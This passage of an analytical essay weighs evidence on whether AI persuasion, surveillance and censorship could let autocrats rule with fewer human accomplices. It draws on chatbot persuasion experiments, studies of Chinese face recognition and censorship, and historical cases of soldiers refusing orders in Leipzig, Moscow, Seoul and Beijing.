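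The comparison favors chatbots, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because they cut the effect of advertisements by 99% and didn't cut the chatbot's. If both kept 14% of their effect, persuading a voter would cost about $7 with advertisements and between $340 and $530 with a chatbot. That may understate the chatbot's effect, since someone who volunteers for a political conversation is probably more attentive than someone waiting for a video to start. Even so, the extra persuasiveness of newer models is far too small to close that gap.

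It would also be hard to reach many people with a chatbot. Of 8,253 people who saw an advertisement offering a dollar to chat with one, 73 sent it at least two messages. Chen and colleagues estimated that showing the advertisement to half the adults in the United States would win about 57,000 votes.

Nearly all of the chatbot's cost comes from getting people to talk to it. If they were already talking to it for other reasons, a conversation would cost 5 cents, the same as showing one video. A ruler who controlled the chatbots that people use for homework and recipes wouldn't have to pay to attract users, much as a ruler who owns the television station doesn't have to buy airtime.

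### An autocrat's audience

Participants in these experiments had agreed to take part and did not risk arrest for disagreeing. They also often did not know who was behind the messages. Hackenburg and colleagues found that people were bad at spotting false claims. There was almost no connection between the share of a persuader's claims that were wrong and whether participants thought the persuader had lied or made things up.

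People who can't check a claim can still distrust the person making it. DellaVigna and Gentzkow describe research showing that American newspapers' endorsements influenced readers when they were unexpected but had no effect when the paper always backed the same party, as Egorov and Sonin's model would predict. A state chatbot that always praised the president would soon resemble such a newspaper. But people can be persuaded even when they know someone has a motive. As Nature Asia (2025) noted, participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and many still shifted their views.

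Volunteers in Britain or Canada could also read the other side's case as soon as the experiment ended, which may be one reason the effects faded. An autocrat can silence the other side and repeat the message every day. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) describes a common assumption among researchers that the effect of partisan media fades quickly after one exposure but builds up with repetition. If that is right, the effect of a single conversation understates what a regime could do with AI. But the Russian results suggest that a monopoly makes television more effective too. AI's added power would therefore be the difference between its effect and television's under the same monopoly, which no experiment has measured.

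Getting people to agree is also very different from getting them to obey. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 participants in Britain to take real actions after talking to an AI, such as signing a petition with their name and email address. Conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the two effects were not significantly correlated. Opinions changed mainly among people who had disagreed, while signatures came mainly from people who were already sympathetic.

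AI may therefore be more useful to an autocrat for rousing supporters than for converting opponents. A regime needs only a sympathetic minority to fill the square outside parliament. But the experiments tested small actions, and shooting at a crowd or joining a coup that may fail is a much bigger decision. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with canvassers, they gave each participant £1 and a chance to give some of it to charity. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7, but about four and a half months later neither had any detectable effect on how participants responded to a new request.

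### Public and private messages

A chatbot talks to one person at a time, so it should be worse than a broadcast at creating common knowledge, even if it is better at arguing.

Suppose a president has just dissolved parliament and wants supporters to surround the building. A thousand people might come, but each will do so only if they expect at least 500 others. A chatbot contacts them all and convinces 700 that the cause is just. That would be enough, but each of them knows only about their own conversation, so they may all stay at home. The chatbot could tell each of them that 699 others have agreed to come, but it could say so even if it were false, so a careful person would learn little from it. An appeal on the evening news might convince only 550 people, but they would know that the others had seen it and could guess from their own reaction how many would come.

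Personalisation makes this problem worse. People who know that a chatbot adapts to each user can't tell from what it told them what it told anyone else. The hacked AI army adviser in Forethought's scenario avoids this problem only if officers expect it to tell everyone the same thing.

Some direct evidence suggests that the audience matters as much as the message. Eric Arias (2019) studied a radio programme in Mexico that discouraged violence against women. Some people heard it privately and others in public, where they knew their neighbours were hearing it too. He found no evidence that listening in private changed attitudes, but listening in public made people more likely to reject the violence.

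People do not always follow a crowd, however. In 2016 the economist Davide Cantoni and colleagues asked university students in Hong Kong whether they planned to join a pro-democracy march, then privately told some of them how many others were planning to go. Those students revised their expectations, so a private message from a trusted source can change what people think others will do. But the students who learned that turnout would be higher than they had thought became less likely to march, apparently because they felt they were not needed. Coups probably work differently, since joining one that fails can be fatal and a soldier has more to gain from others joining.

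A ruler could spend months using AI to persuade supporters privately, then use television to tell them all when to act. Private messages are less effective for coordination, but they don't weaken the ruler's existing broadcasts unless the public has moved so completely to personal chatbots that few people still watch the same news.

Plotters without a television station need privacy in the early stages of a conspiracy, because a public appeal would warn the government. AI could approach many more officers than a few colonels could, but any of those officers might report the plot. A colonel who plans to take part also has an advantage over a chatbot as a recruiter, because each officer he talks to then knows of at least one other person who will join.

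### AI propaganda so far

Governments have been using AI for propaganda for several years, mostly to produce more of the same kind of material. In 2025 Morgan Wack, Carl Ehrett, Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren published a study of a website with ties to Russia that began using a language model in 2023 to rewrite other outlets' articles. The site then published more articles on a wider range of subjects. Survey respondents found these articles about as persuasive as those the site had published before it used the model.

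Investigators have found only small audiences for covert influence operations that use AI. In June 2025, OpenAI described several that had used ChatGPT. One, probably Chinese, wrote posts and then commented on them to make them look popular. Another, of Russian origin, wrote about Germany's 2025 election and had an X account with about 27,000 followers. OpenAI concluded that few of the operations had reached many real people. Anthropic reported the same year that a commercial service had used Claude to run more than 100 fake political accounts and decide when each should like or share a post. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, but none of their posts went viral.

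The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites, shows that publishing a huge number of articles can achieve little if few people read them. Researchers estimated that it published 3.6 million articles in 2024, mostly automatic translations and copies. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in 2025 that the network's main English-language site had fewer than 1,000 visitors a month. NewsGuard suspected that the articles were really aimed at chatbots, which might absorb and repeat them. It found that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time. Other researchers who tested the idea later that year found a rate of about 5%. They thought that chatbots cited the network mainly on subjects that better sources hadn't covered.

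*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that researchers pay too much attention to how much a message affects each person and too little to how many people see it. To illustrate with invented persuasion rates, suppose all 27,000 followers of the account on X read its posts and half already agree. If the account persuaded 20% of the rest, it would win over 2,700 people. A television channel with 20 million viewers, half of whom already agree, would win over 200,000 even if it persuaded only 2% of the rest.

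These cases are better evidence about foreign propaganda than about what a ruler could do at home, because the targets could usually read something else. They also come largely from companies that caught the operations, so more successful ones may have escaped notice. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, covert influence operations and political campaigns now reportedly use AI to hold two-way conversations with the public, the format that did best in the experiments.

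A ruler can find an audience more easily at home. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. China has required public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values" since 2023, so its government can influence the answers without persuading anyone to start a conversation. Most published experiments test a single conversation, so they can't show how years of such answers would affect someone's opinions.

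## Whether AI lets a small staff watch and censor a whole country

A chatbot that argues with citizens can also record their replies. A radio transmitter carries a ruler's speech into every home, but the ruler can't tell which listeners agreed, which switched off and which are planning a strike. To find out, twentieth-century rulers needed people to open letters, listen to phone calls and attend meetings.

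People now leave a digital record of much of what they say and where they go, but someone still has to read it. Ordinary computers can already search it for a name or a banned phrase, so that ability shouldn't count as something AI adds. AI can also recognise a face in a crowd, transcribe speech and work out what a sentence means even if it contains no banned word.

### Watching by hand

East Germany came about as close as any state has to watching everybody by hand. By 1988 its secret police, the Stasi, had 91,015 full-time staff and 189,000 unofficial collaborators, or informers, according to the Stasi Records Archive. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) gives the same number of informers for 1989, in a country of 16 million. The Stasi thus had one full-time employee for every 176 people and one informer for every 85.

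These ratios slightly exaggerate how many people were watching East Germans, because the full-time staff included soldiers, bodyguards and foreign intelligence officers, and some informers lived in West Germany. But the ratios also leave out informers who worked for the ordinary criminal police.

The Stasi also struggled to use what it collected. It left behind 111 kilometres of documents, and the Stasi Records Archive's *About the Archives* describes file cards from about 5,700 indexes. An officer who wanted to know everything about one person might have had to search many of these indexes. An ordinary database could have merged the cards, but someone would still have had to listen to the calls and write the reports.

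### Four hundred listeners and a hundred thousand mistakes

Suppose a government wants to hear everything that ten million people say on the phone, and each of them talks for 20 minutes a day. That is about 3.3 million hours of talk a day. With eight-hour shifts, the government would need about 417,000 listeners, far more than the Stasi's staff and informers combined. If software transcribes the calls and passes on only 0.1% of the talk, the government would need about 417 listeners.

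The software could also be much cheaper than the listeners. At an invented price of a tenth of a cent per minute, it would cost $200,000 a day, while 417,000 listeners paid $20 a day each would cost more than $8 million. But the software is only useful if it passes on the right 0.1%.

Suppose a country of 10 million people has 1,000 plotters, or one person in 10,000, and the software is wrong about 1% of plotters and 1% of everyone else. It would flag 990 plotters and about 100,000 innocent people, so fewer than one in a hundred of the people it flags would be plotters.

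Because of false alarms, listening to everything the flagged people say would take about 4,200 listeners, ten times as many as the government expected. If investigators instead spent two days on each person, about 900 could get through the list in a year. Either number is still a tiny fraction of the Stasi's staff. The software is therefore still useful to a ruler, but it can only produce a list of people to investigate.

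A second program with the same error rate could shorten the list. If its mistakes were independent of the first program's, both would flag 980 plotters and only 1,000 innocent people. But the two programs would probably make many of the same mistakes, such as flagging a human-rights lawyer who often talks to dissidents.

The same software is more useful to a ruler when the group being watched is small and plotting is more common in it. Suppose 20 of 10,000 army officers are planning a coup. The software would flag nearly all 20, along with about 100 innocent colleagues, so about one in six flagged officers would be guilty. But officers who know they are likely targets can leave their phones at home, and arresting a hundred loyal officers may give others a reason to plot.

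Some governments hardly care about false alarms. The Integrated Joint Operations Platform, one of the systems that Sania and colleagues studied, combines data on people in Xinjiang, China, and flags those it rates suspicious. According to Chinese government documents that journalists obtained in 2019, it flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang during one week in June 2017. The authorities sent 15,683 of them to internment camps and formally detained another 706. It is very unlikely that most of these people were planning anything. A government willing to lock up so many people can use inaccurate software, but it still needs enough guards to hold them.

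### Face recognition and unrest in Chinese cities

Worked examples can show how much labour AI might save, but not whether it keeps a population quiet. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied whether local police in China's prefectures (the level of government below the province) bought face-recognition AI after unrest, and whether there was less unrest once they had it.

The data on unrest came from a database that automatically collects events from news reports. It listed 9,267 protests, political demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. The data on AI came from a search of nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, which found about 28,000 between face-recognition companies and the police or other security bodies. In one 2018 contract, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that could cover at least 30 million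 people.

When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of AI rose by about a fifth of a standard deviation in the next quarter. Purchases had hardly risen before the unrest, which suggests that the police were reacting to it.

It is harder to tell whether the AI worked. Police buy more of it where they expect trouble, so comparing places with more and less AI might make it look like a cause of unrest. To avoid this problem, Beraja and colleagues used 18 weather measures to predict how much unrest each prefecture would have. Weather is useful here because, when there are already protests elsewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder or rain help determine whether people in a particular place protest too. The researchers then checked whether the same kind of weather led to less unrest where the police had already bought more AI.

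One standard deviation more AI reduced the effect of the weather on unrest by about a quarter, or by about half where the police had also bought more high-resolution cameras. Cameras without AI did not reduce unrest. A camera has limited value if nobody has time to watch the footage. These results are some of the best evidence for AI's added power, because they separate the effect of AI from that of ordinary equipment the police could have bought anyway.

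To test whether the prefectures that bought AI were simply better run, Beraja and colleagues looked at AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, and found no significant effect on unrest. Accounting for police hiring barely changed the result for police AI.

This result still calls for caution because only the weather was random. Prefectures that bought more AI may have changed their policing in other ways that the researchers couldn't see. The estimate is also imprecise. In the simplest version of the analysis, it is statistically significant only at the weak 10% level, although the significance is stronger in some other versions.

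The news data could also be misleading, because police who got better at hiding unrest would appear to have prevented it. Beraja and colleagues reply that Chinese censors have generally not suppressed reports of local unrest. They also found similar results for protests, demands and threats, which differ in sensitivity. This makes censorship a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out.

Many of the events in the study were local disputes that didn't threaten the regime. Reducing local protests helps a ruler, but it doesn't tell us much about whether AI could stop a national uprising or a conspiracy of generals. The study therefore doesn't show that face recognition keeps the Communist Party in power, and Beraja and colleagues don't claim that it does.

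The purchases also helped the AI industry. Companies produced about 49% more software in the two years after their first security contract in a place with recent unrest, and some of it was for commercial customers. They became more likely to export, so a large autocracy can pay for the development of surveillance tools that smaller ones later buy.

Police departments that bought AI hired fewer officers a year later, and more of their recruits went into desk jobs instead of patrols. This fits the idea that AI reduces the number of people needed for surveillance. However, the fall in hiring is much smaller than the drop from 417,000 listeners to 417.

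### More arrests and fewer hospital beds

A government can prevent protests by making people content or by arresting the organisers. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, argues that surveillance makes arrests more attractive. A ruler who can't tell committed opponents from people with ordinary complaints has to keep the latter satisfied, with things like clinics and farm subsidies, so that they don't join the opposition. If surveillance identifies the committed opponents, the ruler can arrest them and spend less on everyone else. In selectorate theory, rulers provide less for the public when they need fewer supporters. Xu argues that they may also provide less when they know more about their opponents.

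He tested this on the Golden Shield Project, a Chinese police surveillance network. Its first phase linked population databases to identity checks at places such as hotels and railway stations, and to software that searched the internet for keywords. Some prefectures finished this phase by 2005 and others later. Afterwards, local spending on police, prosecutors and courts was about 4 to 12% higher in the early prefectures than it would otherwise have been. Their spending on welfare and agriculture grew more slowly than elsewhere, and the shortfall was larger than the extra security spending.

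The second phase brought street cameras to about 660 pilot counties between 2008 and 2012. Each of these counties then arrested about 0.1 more political activists a year, nearly doubling the average of 0.13. The counties also ended up with about 2% fewer hospital beds than they would have had without the cameras.

Xu's results are better evidence about ordinary computers than about AI. The first phase relied on databases and keyword searches, and the second began before face recognition could reliably identify people in a crowd. The results suggest that police could already find many opponents without AI. His arrest figures come from lists that human-rights groups helped compile, which probably miss many cases. By 2017, police in the pilot counties were arresting no more people than police in the other counties. Xu suggests that the police may have run out of dissidents to arrest, or that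 people may have learned to hide.

In an even simpler example from Venezuela, Hugo Chávez's government obtained the names of several million voters who had signed petitions to remove him from office, and in 2004 distributed the list to officials in a program called Maisanta. Xu cites research that found a 5% drop in earnings among people listed as opponents. The government didn't need AI to identify them because they had signed their names, but AI would be more useful against people who had never signed anything.

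### Language models as censors

Censorship used to take a lot of labour too. In 2013 the political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts reported that some Chinese websites employed up to 1,000 censors each, and that China also had between 20,000 and 50,000 internet police. They found that the censors often left criticism of the government alone and deleted posts that might bring a crowd together. That distinction is hard to make with a list of banned words.

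Keyword filters are also easy to evade. Chinese internet users have written "May 35th" for the killing of protesters in Beijing on 4 June 1989. Censors can add each new phrase to the filter once they notice it, but users will soon invent another. A language model can often infer what an unfamiliar phrase means from context.

In March 2025 the news site TechCrunch described a leaked Chinese dataset of 133,000 pieces of text for a language model to check for sensitive content. Some were complaints about rural poverty or police who extorted money from business owners. One used an old saying about monkeys scattering when a tree falls, which can refer to a leader losing power. Nobody has established who made the dataset, and it doesn't show how well the system worked. But it suggests that somebody was trying to automate judgements that used to require a person.

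The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a research organisation partly funded by the Australian government, reported in December 2025 that AI did much of the online censorship in China. Companies still needed human reviewers to judge political and cultural meaning.

AI can replace people more completely in censorship than in surveillance. Software that flags a post can also delete it, so no officer has to visit anyone's home. Mistakes also matter less, because wrongly deleting a post usually just annoys the person who wrote it, while wrongly imprisoning someone may turn their family against the government. The government still needs help, mostly from the companies that run the platforms, but it can threaten to close those companies.

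Police are interested in language models as well. In 2025 OpenAI banned several accounts that appeared to have links to Chinese government bodies. The users had asked ChatGPT to help plan surveillance tools. One would search social media for political and religious content, and another would compare transport bookings with police records to warn of travel by Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people from Xinjiang. The users wanted help with proposals, so their requests don't prove that anyone built the tools.

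Outside China, the Israeli army's surveillance of Palestinians has come close to the example of listening to everyone. *The Guardian* and two partner publications reported in 2025 that the army's Unit 8200 had stored huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's computers, and that people in the unit described its aim as "a million calls an hour". They also reported that the unit was training a language model on intercepted conversations. Microsoft cut off some of the unit's services that September, but the unit had reportedly already moved the recordings. As in Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department, one company's refusal made the work somewhat harder but did not stop it.

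Democracies use similar tools, which could help a leader who planned a self-coup. Sania and colleagues expected the features that enable repression to differ considerably between types of government, but found that democracies and autocracies share many of them, such as weak supervision and the use of administrative data for policing. An elected president who wanted to track opponents might therefore inherit a working system instead of having to build one.

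### What frightened people don't tell a ruler

The economist Ronald Wintrobe argued in the 1990s that dictators face a dilemma. The more people fear a ruler, the less willing they are to say what they think, so a powerful ruler may have little idea how much support he has. Félix, Duarte and colleagues complain in *Political survival in autocracies in the AI era* that most economic models of autocracy ignore this lack of knowledge.

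*Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) argues that AI that reads everything people write could leave a regime worse informed, because it may repeat the regime's own beliefs back to it. A democratic government can learn from elections and newspapers that it is wrong, but a dictator who has suppressed both may trust the AI because nobody is left to contradict it.

Frightened people produce misleading data. Suppose 40% of a country opposes the ruler, but three quarters of those people post only praise. Software that reads every post will count only 10% of the country as opposed. Reading ten times as many posts won't help, because the other 30% still won't say what they think.

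Censorship makes the data even worse. The political scientist Eddie Yang tested this with Chinese social media posts in a working paper, *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*. He found that the more censorship and repression there had been in the past, the less accurately AI decided what to censor. Its performance fell most in crises, when people began to say things they had previously kept to themselves. This is a serious weakness because rulers need the system most in a crisis. More data of the same kind did not easily solve the problem.

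Software can also appear to confirm its own mistakes. In 2016 Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran a crime-prediction program on data about drug arrests in Oakland, California. It would have sent officers mainly to neighbourhoods where police had already made many arrests, although estimates suggested that drug use was spread much more evenly across the city. The extra officers would then have made more arrests there, making the prediction look right. The problem could be worse in a dictatorship, because interrogators can force innocent suspects to confess, and an officer who reports that a suspect is innocent may also come under suspicion.

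The main reply is that finding opponents is different from measuring public opinion. A person can praise the president online every day and still carry a phone that records a visit to a secret meeting. Records of movement, purchases and contacts are harder to fake than opinions. Yang also found that data from freer countries made the AI better at censoring, so a regime can improve its censorship by using arguments from abroad that its own citizens aren't allowed to have.

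Xu accepts that arrests may teach people to hide their views, but thinks governments can limit this by making surveillance and repression less visible. *Democratization in the age of artificial intelligence* (2024) similarly argues that AI allows autocracies to control people less conspicuously. But surveillance frightens people less when it is hidden. A few well-publicised arrests can keep people afraid, though they will also make people more careful about what they say.

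Fear doesn't always keep people quiet, either. In *State surveillance and collective dissent*, Nandong uses a theoretical model to show that surveillance can encourage dissent when citizens have access to public information, because it gives them an opportunity to coordinate. No one has shown how often this happens in practice.

China's protests of November 2022 gave some support to both sides. After a fire killed at least ten people in Xinjiang's capital, Urumqi, crowds in many cities protested against the government's strict Covid rules. Some people held up blank sheets of paper, which had no text to censor. One of the world's most extensive surveillance systems had failed to prevent the protests, and within weeks the government abandoned most of the rules. But police used phone data to trace people who had been near the protests, and detained some of them.

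Together with the experiments and the studies of local unrest, this suggests that AI is much better at finding particular people than at measuring a ruler's popularity. A ruler may use it for years to arrest the organisers of ordinary protests and still get no warning that people across the whole country have lost patience with him.

### Who acts on a flag

According to Xu, when someone on a Chinese police blacklist buys a ticket to Beijing to complain to the central government, a computer system automatically alerts the local police, who send officers to stop the traveller. The system replaces the clerk who would have checked the passenger lists, but the police still need officers to make the stop.

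The same is true of most other work that follows surveillance.

| Task | People needed before AI | People still needed with the AI of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Collect information | Informers, wiretap staff, patrols | Technicians, and informers for what nobody records |
| Read and listen | Possibly hundreds of thousands | Perhaps hundreds or thousands of reviewers |
| Delete posts | Thousands of censors | Reviewers for difficult cases |
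| Check suspects | Investigators | Investigators, though software can help |
| Arrest and imprison | Police, judges and guards | Police, judges and guards |

Even collecting information still takes many people. According to a 2019 Human Rights Watch report, officials in Xinjiang visited homes and typed residents' details into a phone app connected to the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. They also received instructions through the app on whom to investigate. *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State*, by Deng, Demes and Chen, describes how China has merged digital surveillance with grassroots organisations nationwide.

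The political scientist Minxin Pei estimated in 2024 that around 1% of China's population act as informers. If he is right, China has about as many informers for its size as East Germany had in 1989, despite its cameras. His estimate is very uncertain because it relies on scattered local records. China may also keep so many informers more from habit than need, since the party built these networks long before it had AI and has little reason to disband them. But the estimate is a good reason to doubt that any government already watches its whole population with a small staff.

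Robots and drones might eventually take over some arrests and guard duty. Until then, surveillance can make human officers more obedient. Human Rights Watch found that the Xinjiang app let supervisors assign tasks to officials and check their performance. An officer who didn't want to arrest a neighbour could once have claimed that nobody was home, but this is riskier when the supervisor can track both their phones. This surveillance is less useful if a whole police station refuses, because the ruler then has to find someone else to arrest the police.

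## What happened when accomplices refused, and when rulers needed fewer of them

The argument that AI could free rulers from their accomplices depends on accomplices having restrained rulers in the past. Accomplices have certainly removed many rulers, but it is less clear how often this protected anyone else, or how often a refusal decided the outcome rather than resulted from it.

### Who removes dictators

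The count of 205 coups among 303 authoritarian rulers, which Egorov and Sonin cite, includes only rulers who lost power unconstitutionally. It comes from Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, which covers 1946 to 2008 and leaves out leaders who died naturally in office, lost an election or handed over power under the regime's own rules. Svolik could determine how 303 of the remaining 316 leaders fell. Regime insiders removed 205, popular uprisings removed 32, and 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise. Assassins killed 20 and foreign intervention removed 16.

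About a third of the dictators in Svolik's data never lost power unconstitutionally, so insiders removed somewhat under half of the total. *Mass Protests and the Military* (Croissant, Kuehn and Eschenauer, 2018) cites another dataset, in which coups removed a third of the autocrats who fell between 1950 and 2012 and nonviolent mass protests removed 7%. In both datasets, insiders removed more dictators than mass protests did.

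Svolik explains that no court can enforce the bargain between a dictator and the generals or party bosses he needs, and that either side can turn to violence. If the dictator takes more than his share, the allies' only real protection is the threat to replace him.

Some dictators escape the threat of being overthrown by their allies. Each time a ruler grabs more power and his allies fail to respond, they become less able to respond the next time, and eventually they may be unable to remove him. Svolik gives Stalin, Saddam Hussein and Muammar Gaddafi as examples. None of them fell to his inner circle. Stalin died of a stroke, a foreign invasion removed Saddam and an uprising overthrew Gaddafi. All three still needed huge numbers of people to do their work, but they managed, without AI, to make it too dangerous for those people to act together.

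Insiders who remove a dictator often want his job. In October 2025 an elite army unit in Madagascar refused to help put down youth protests against President Andry Rajoelina. He fled, and within days a colonel from the unit was running the country. Svolik's figures are good evidence that rulers depend on accomplices, but they provide little evidence about whether the public benefits when insiders remove a ruler.

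### Leipzig, October 1989

By early October 1989, crowds were marching through Leipzig in East Germany every Monday evening to demand reform. The party leader, Erich Honecker, told regional officials to prevent further unrest. To stop the march on 9 October, the authorities assembled about 8,000 police, soldiers and members of the factory militias, part-time units that the party ran in workplaces. Historians have found no clear order to shoot, but many people in the city expected one, since East Germany's leaders had publicly supported the killings in Beijing that June.

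About 70,000 people marched, far more than the police had planned for. Some militiamen had stayed at home. Three local party secretaries joined the conductor Kurt Masur and two others in an appeal for calm, which loudspeakers carried across the city centre. The acting regional party chief, Helmut Hackenberg, telephoned Berlin for instructions, and Egon Krenz, the Politburo member responsible for security, said he would call back. Hackenberg told the police to hold back without waiting for the call. By the time Krenz rang to agree, the march was nearly over.

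Those in this chain of command hesitated, with good reason given the size of the crowd, but none openly rebelled. It also mattered that Mikhail Gorbachev kept the more than 300,000 Soviet troops in East Germany in their barracks. *Jumping on the Bandwagon* (Dworschak 2020) cites research that treats his inaction as a spur to large-scale defections. Honecker resigned nine days after the march, and other party leaders lost power soon afterwards. According to Croissant and colleagues, they had pressed him to go because they feared that his hard line would bring them all down.

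### Moscow, August 1991

On 18 August 1991 the head of the KGB, the defence minister and other senior Soviet officials confined Gorbachev to his holiday home in Crimea. The next morning they sent tanks into Moscow. Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of the Russian republic, denounced the coup from the top of a tank outside the republic's parliament, the White House. Tens of thousands of people gathered to protect the building.

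The plotters of the 1991 Soviet coup planned to storm the Russian parliament building in Moscow, where Boris Yeltsin was based, on the night of 20 August. The KGB's Alpha commandos would lead the attack, with paratroopers and interior ministry troops in support. Alpha's officers inspected the site, warned of heavy casualties and said they wouldn't go in. Pavel Grachev, who commanded the paratroopers, was already in touch with Yeltsin's side, and the interior ministry's troops stayed away. On 21 August the defence minister ordered the army out of Moscow.

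These accounts need some caution because, once the coup had failed, every officer had a reason to say he had refused, and some of the plotters denied ever giving a final order to attack. The plotters also made mistakes that had nothing to do with disobedience. Alpha's men surrounded Yeltsin's country house on the first morning, but nobody told them to arrest him, so he drove to Moscow.

Two years later, Yeltsin himself wanted soldiers to attack the White House. In September 1993 he unlawfully dissolved the Russian parliament, and many of its members barricaded themselves inside the building. The army hesitated again, and Grachev, by then defence minister, asked for a written order. Yeltsin signed one, and on 4 October tanks shelled the White House. Armed supporters of the parliament had attacked Moscow's television centre the night before, which made the order easier to justify. The generals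 were probably also more certain than in 1991 about who would win.

### Seoul, December 2024

President Yoon Suk Yeol's attempted self-coup in South Korea lasted about six hours. At about 10.30 pm on 3 December 2024 he declared martial law on television, and a military decree banned all political activity. The constitution required him to lift martial law if a majority of the National Assembly voted to end it, so he needed to stop the members from voting. Police blocked the gates, and special forces flew to the building.

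An officer controlling the airspace over Seoul had not been told about the plan and held up the helicopters for about forty minutes. The special forces commander, Kwak Jong-keun, later testified that Yoon had phoned and ordered him to break down the doors and drag people out, and that he hadn't done it. Yoon disputed this. Hong Jang-won, a deputy head of the intelligence service, said he had ignored an instruction to help arrest politicians. Many of the soldiers who reached the Assembly moved slowly and tried not to hurt anyone.

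Meanwhile, staff piled furniture against the doors, crowds got in the soldiers' way, and members climbed over the fence. At about 1 a.m. all 190 members present voted to end martial law, and Yoon gave in before dawn. When the Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025, it credited the quick vote to citizens' resistance and to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders only passively.

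Korean special forces were less reluctant in May 1980, when they killed civilians in the city of Gwangju for a military leadership under General Chun Doo-hwan. Chun then ruled for most of the decade, but a court convicted him in 1996, so the officers of 2024 knew they might also face trial.

### Beijing and Tehran

In May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded China's 38th Group Army, received an order to take about 15,000 soldiers into Beijing and enforce martial law against student protesters. He refused to lead them. The army's leaders replaced him, sent his troops in under other officers and brought in more units from several regions. Crowds blocked the first columns, and the soldiers held back. On the night of 3 June they shot their way towards Tiananmen Square, and Xu's old army did some of the worst killing. A military court sentenced Xu to five years in prison. Croissant and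 colleagues mention isolated reports of soldiers fraternising with demonstrators, but no intact unit joined the opposition.

One general's refusal barely slowed China's leaders because they had plenty of other units and about two weeks to bring them in. Yoon had two and a half hours before the Assembly voted, so a general's refusal could have mattered a great deal in Seoul.

The Iranian government also found enough people to carry out its orders in January 2026. Shopkeepers in Tehran had gone on strike in late December over the collapse of the currency, and protests had spread across the country. On 8 January the authorities cut off the internet, and that night and the next, security forces shot protesters in many cities. The government later acknowledged more than 3,000 deaths, and human-rights groups reported many more. No large unit changed sides, and the protests soon died down.

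Iran relies heavily on the Revolutionary Guards, a military force separate from the regular army, and on their volunteer militia, the Basij. Both select members partly for ideological commitment, and the Guards own large businesses that a new government might take away. Many members therefore had strong reasons to obey even an order to shoot.

### Counting defections

Cases like these can easily be picked to suit either side, so political scientists have tried to count them. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008) covers 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of which aimed to overthrow a regime, expel an occupier or win independence. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. Security forces defected in about 52% of the successful nonviolent campaigns, where defection means a large-scale breakdown in carrying out the regime's orders.

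They estimate that defections multiplied a nonviolent campaign's odds of success against failure by forty-six, which is different from multiplying its probability of success by forty-six. If a campaign without defections had one chance of success for every ten of failure, or about 9%, defections would raise that to 46 chances for every ten, or about 82%, leaving partial successes aside. The effect is very large, but the estimate rests on only 94 campaigns. They found no significant effect for violent campaigns.

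Stephan and Chenoweth warn that their data can't establish cause. They recorded whether defections had happened by the end of a campaign, but not when. A regiment that changed sides when the ruler was already fleeing would count the same as one whose refusal made him flee. The data also omit campaigns that police crushed at the start.

Croissant and colleagues looked more closely at the army, identifying 40 crises between 1946 and 2014 in which mostly peaceful crowds demanded that an autocrat step down, the police had failed to contain them, and the ruler needed soldiers to stay in power.

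| What the army did | Crises | Ruler gone within a year | Democracy within three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used large-scale violence on protesters | 19 | 12 | 5 |
| Stayed in barracks or backed the protesters | 15 | 13 | 12 |
| Carried out a coup | 6 | 6 | 2 |

Rulers fell in 19 of the 21 crises in which the army abandoned them, but also in 12 of the 19 in which it fired on the crowds. That gap is much smaller than the figure of forty-six suggests, although the two studies measure different things. The gap is larger for democracy, which followed in 12 of the 15 cases where soldiers refused without taking power themselves, but in only 5 of the 19 where they obeyed.

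Obedient soldiers seem to protect a regime better than they protect its leader. In Poland in 1970, the army and police crushed an uprising of shipyard workers. The Communist Party leader's colleagues then replaced him, but the party ruled for nearly twenty more years.

*The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth, 2020) extended the count to 2019 and found that 51% of completed nonviolent campaigns had succeeded since 1900, but fewer than 34% since 2010. The Nonviolent Action Lab at Harvard's Ash Center reports that mass movements demanding democracy have lost in about 90% of cases since 2010.

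Chenoweth thinks changes in the movements explain more of the decline than government tactics do, though governments may have learned to infiltrate movements and provoke them into violence. At its peak, the average campaign involved 2.7% of the population in the 1990s but only 1.3% after 2010, and larger movements are more likely to cause defections. Recent movements have also relied too much on demonstrations and neglected strikes. The decline began before face recognition was common, so AI can't have started it.

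It is also uncertain how much peaceful protest encourages soldiers to refuse. Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2025), in *Disaggregating Defection*, call the evidence limited and mixed, partly because researchers have lumped different kinds of disloyalty together. Security forces are more likely to shirk or quit when protesters are peaceful, and more likely to desert or switch sides when protesters are armed. Leipzig and Seoul fit this pattern, because almost everyone who mattered there stalled and hardly anyone changed sides.

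### Do soldiers only desert losers?

Soldiers don't want to fight for the losing side, so their refusal may be a result of a ruler's defeat rather than its cause. Dworschak uses this idea, which he calls bandwagoning, to explain why some armies defect and others don't. Tunisia's soldiers resented having to help put down uprisings in 1978 and 1984, but they had little trouble winning and nobody disobeyed. In 2011 protests overwhelmed the police, and the army sided with the protesters. The soldiers had been reluctant before, so the difference in 2011 was probably that the government was less likely to survive.

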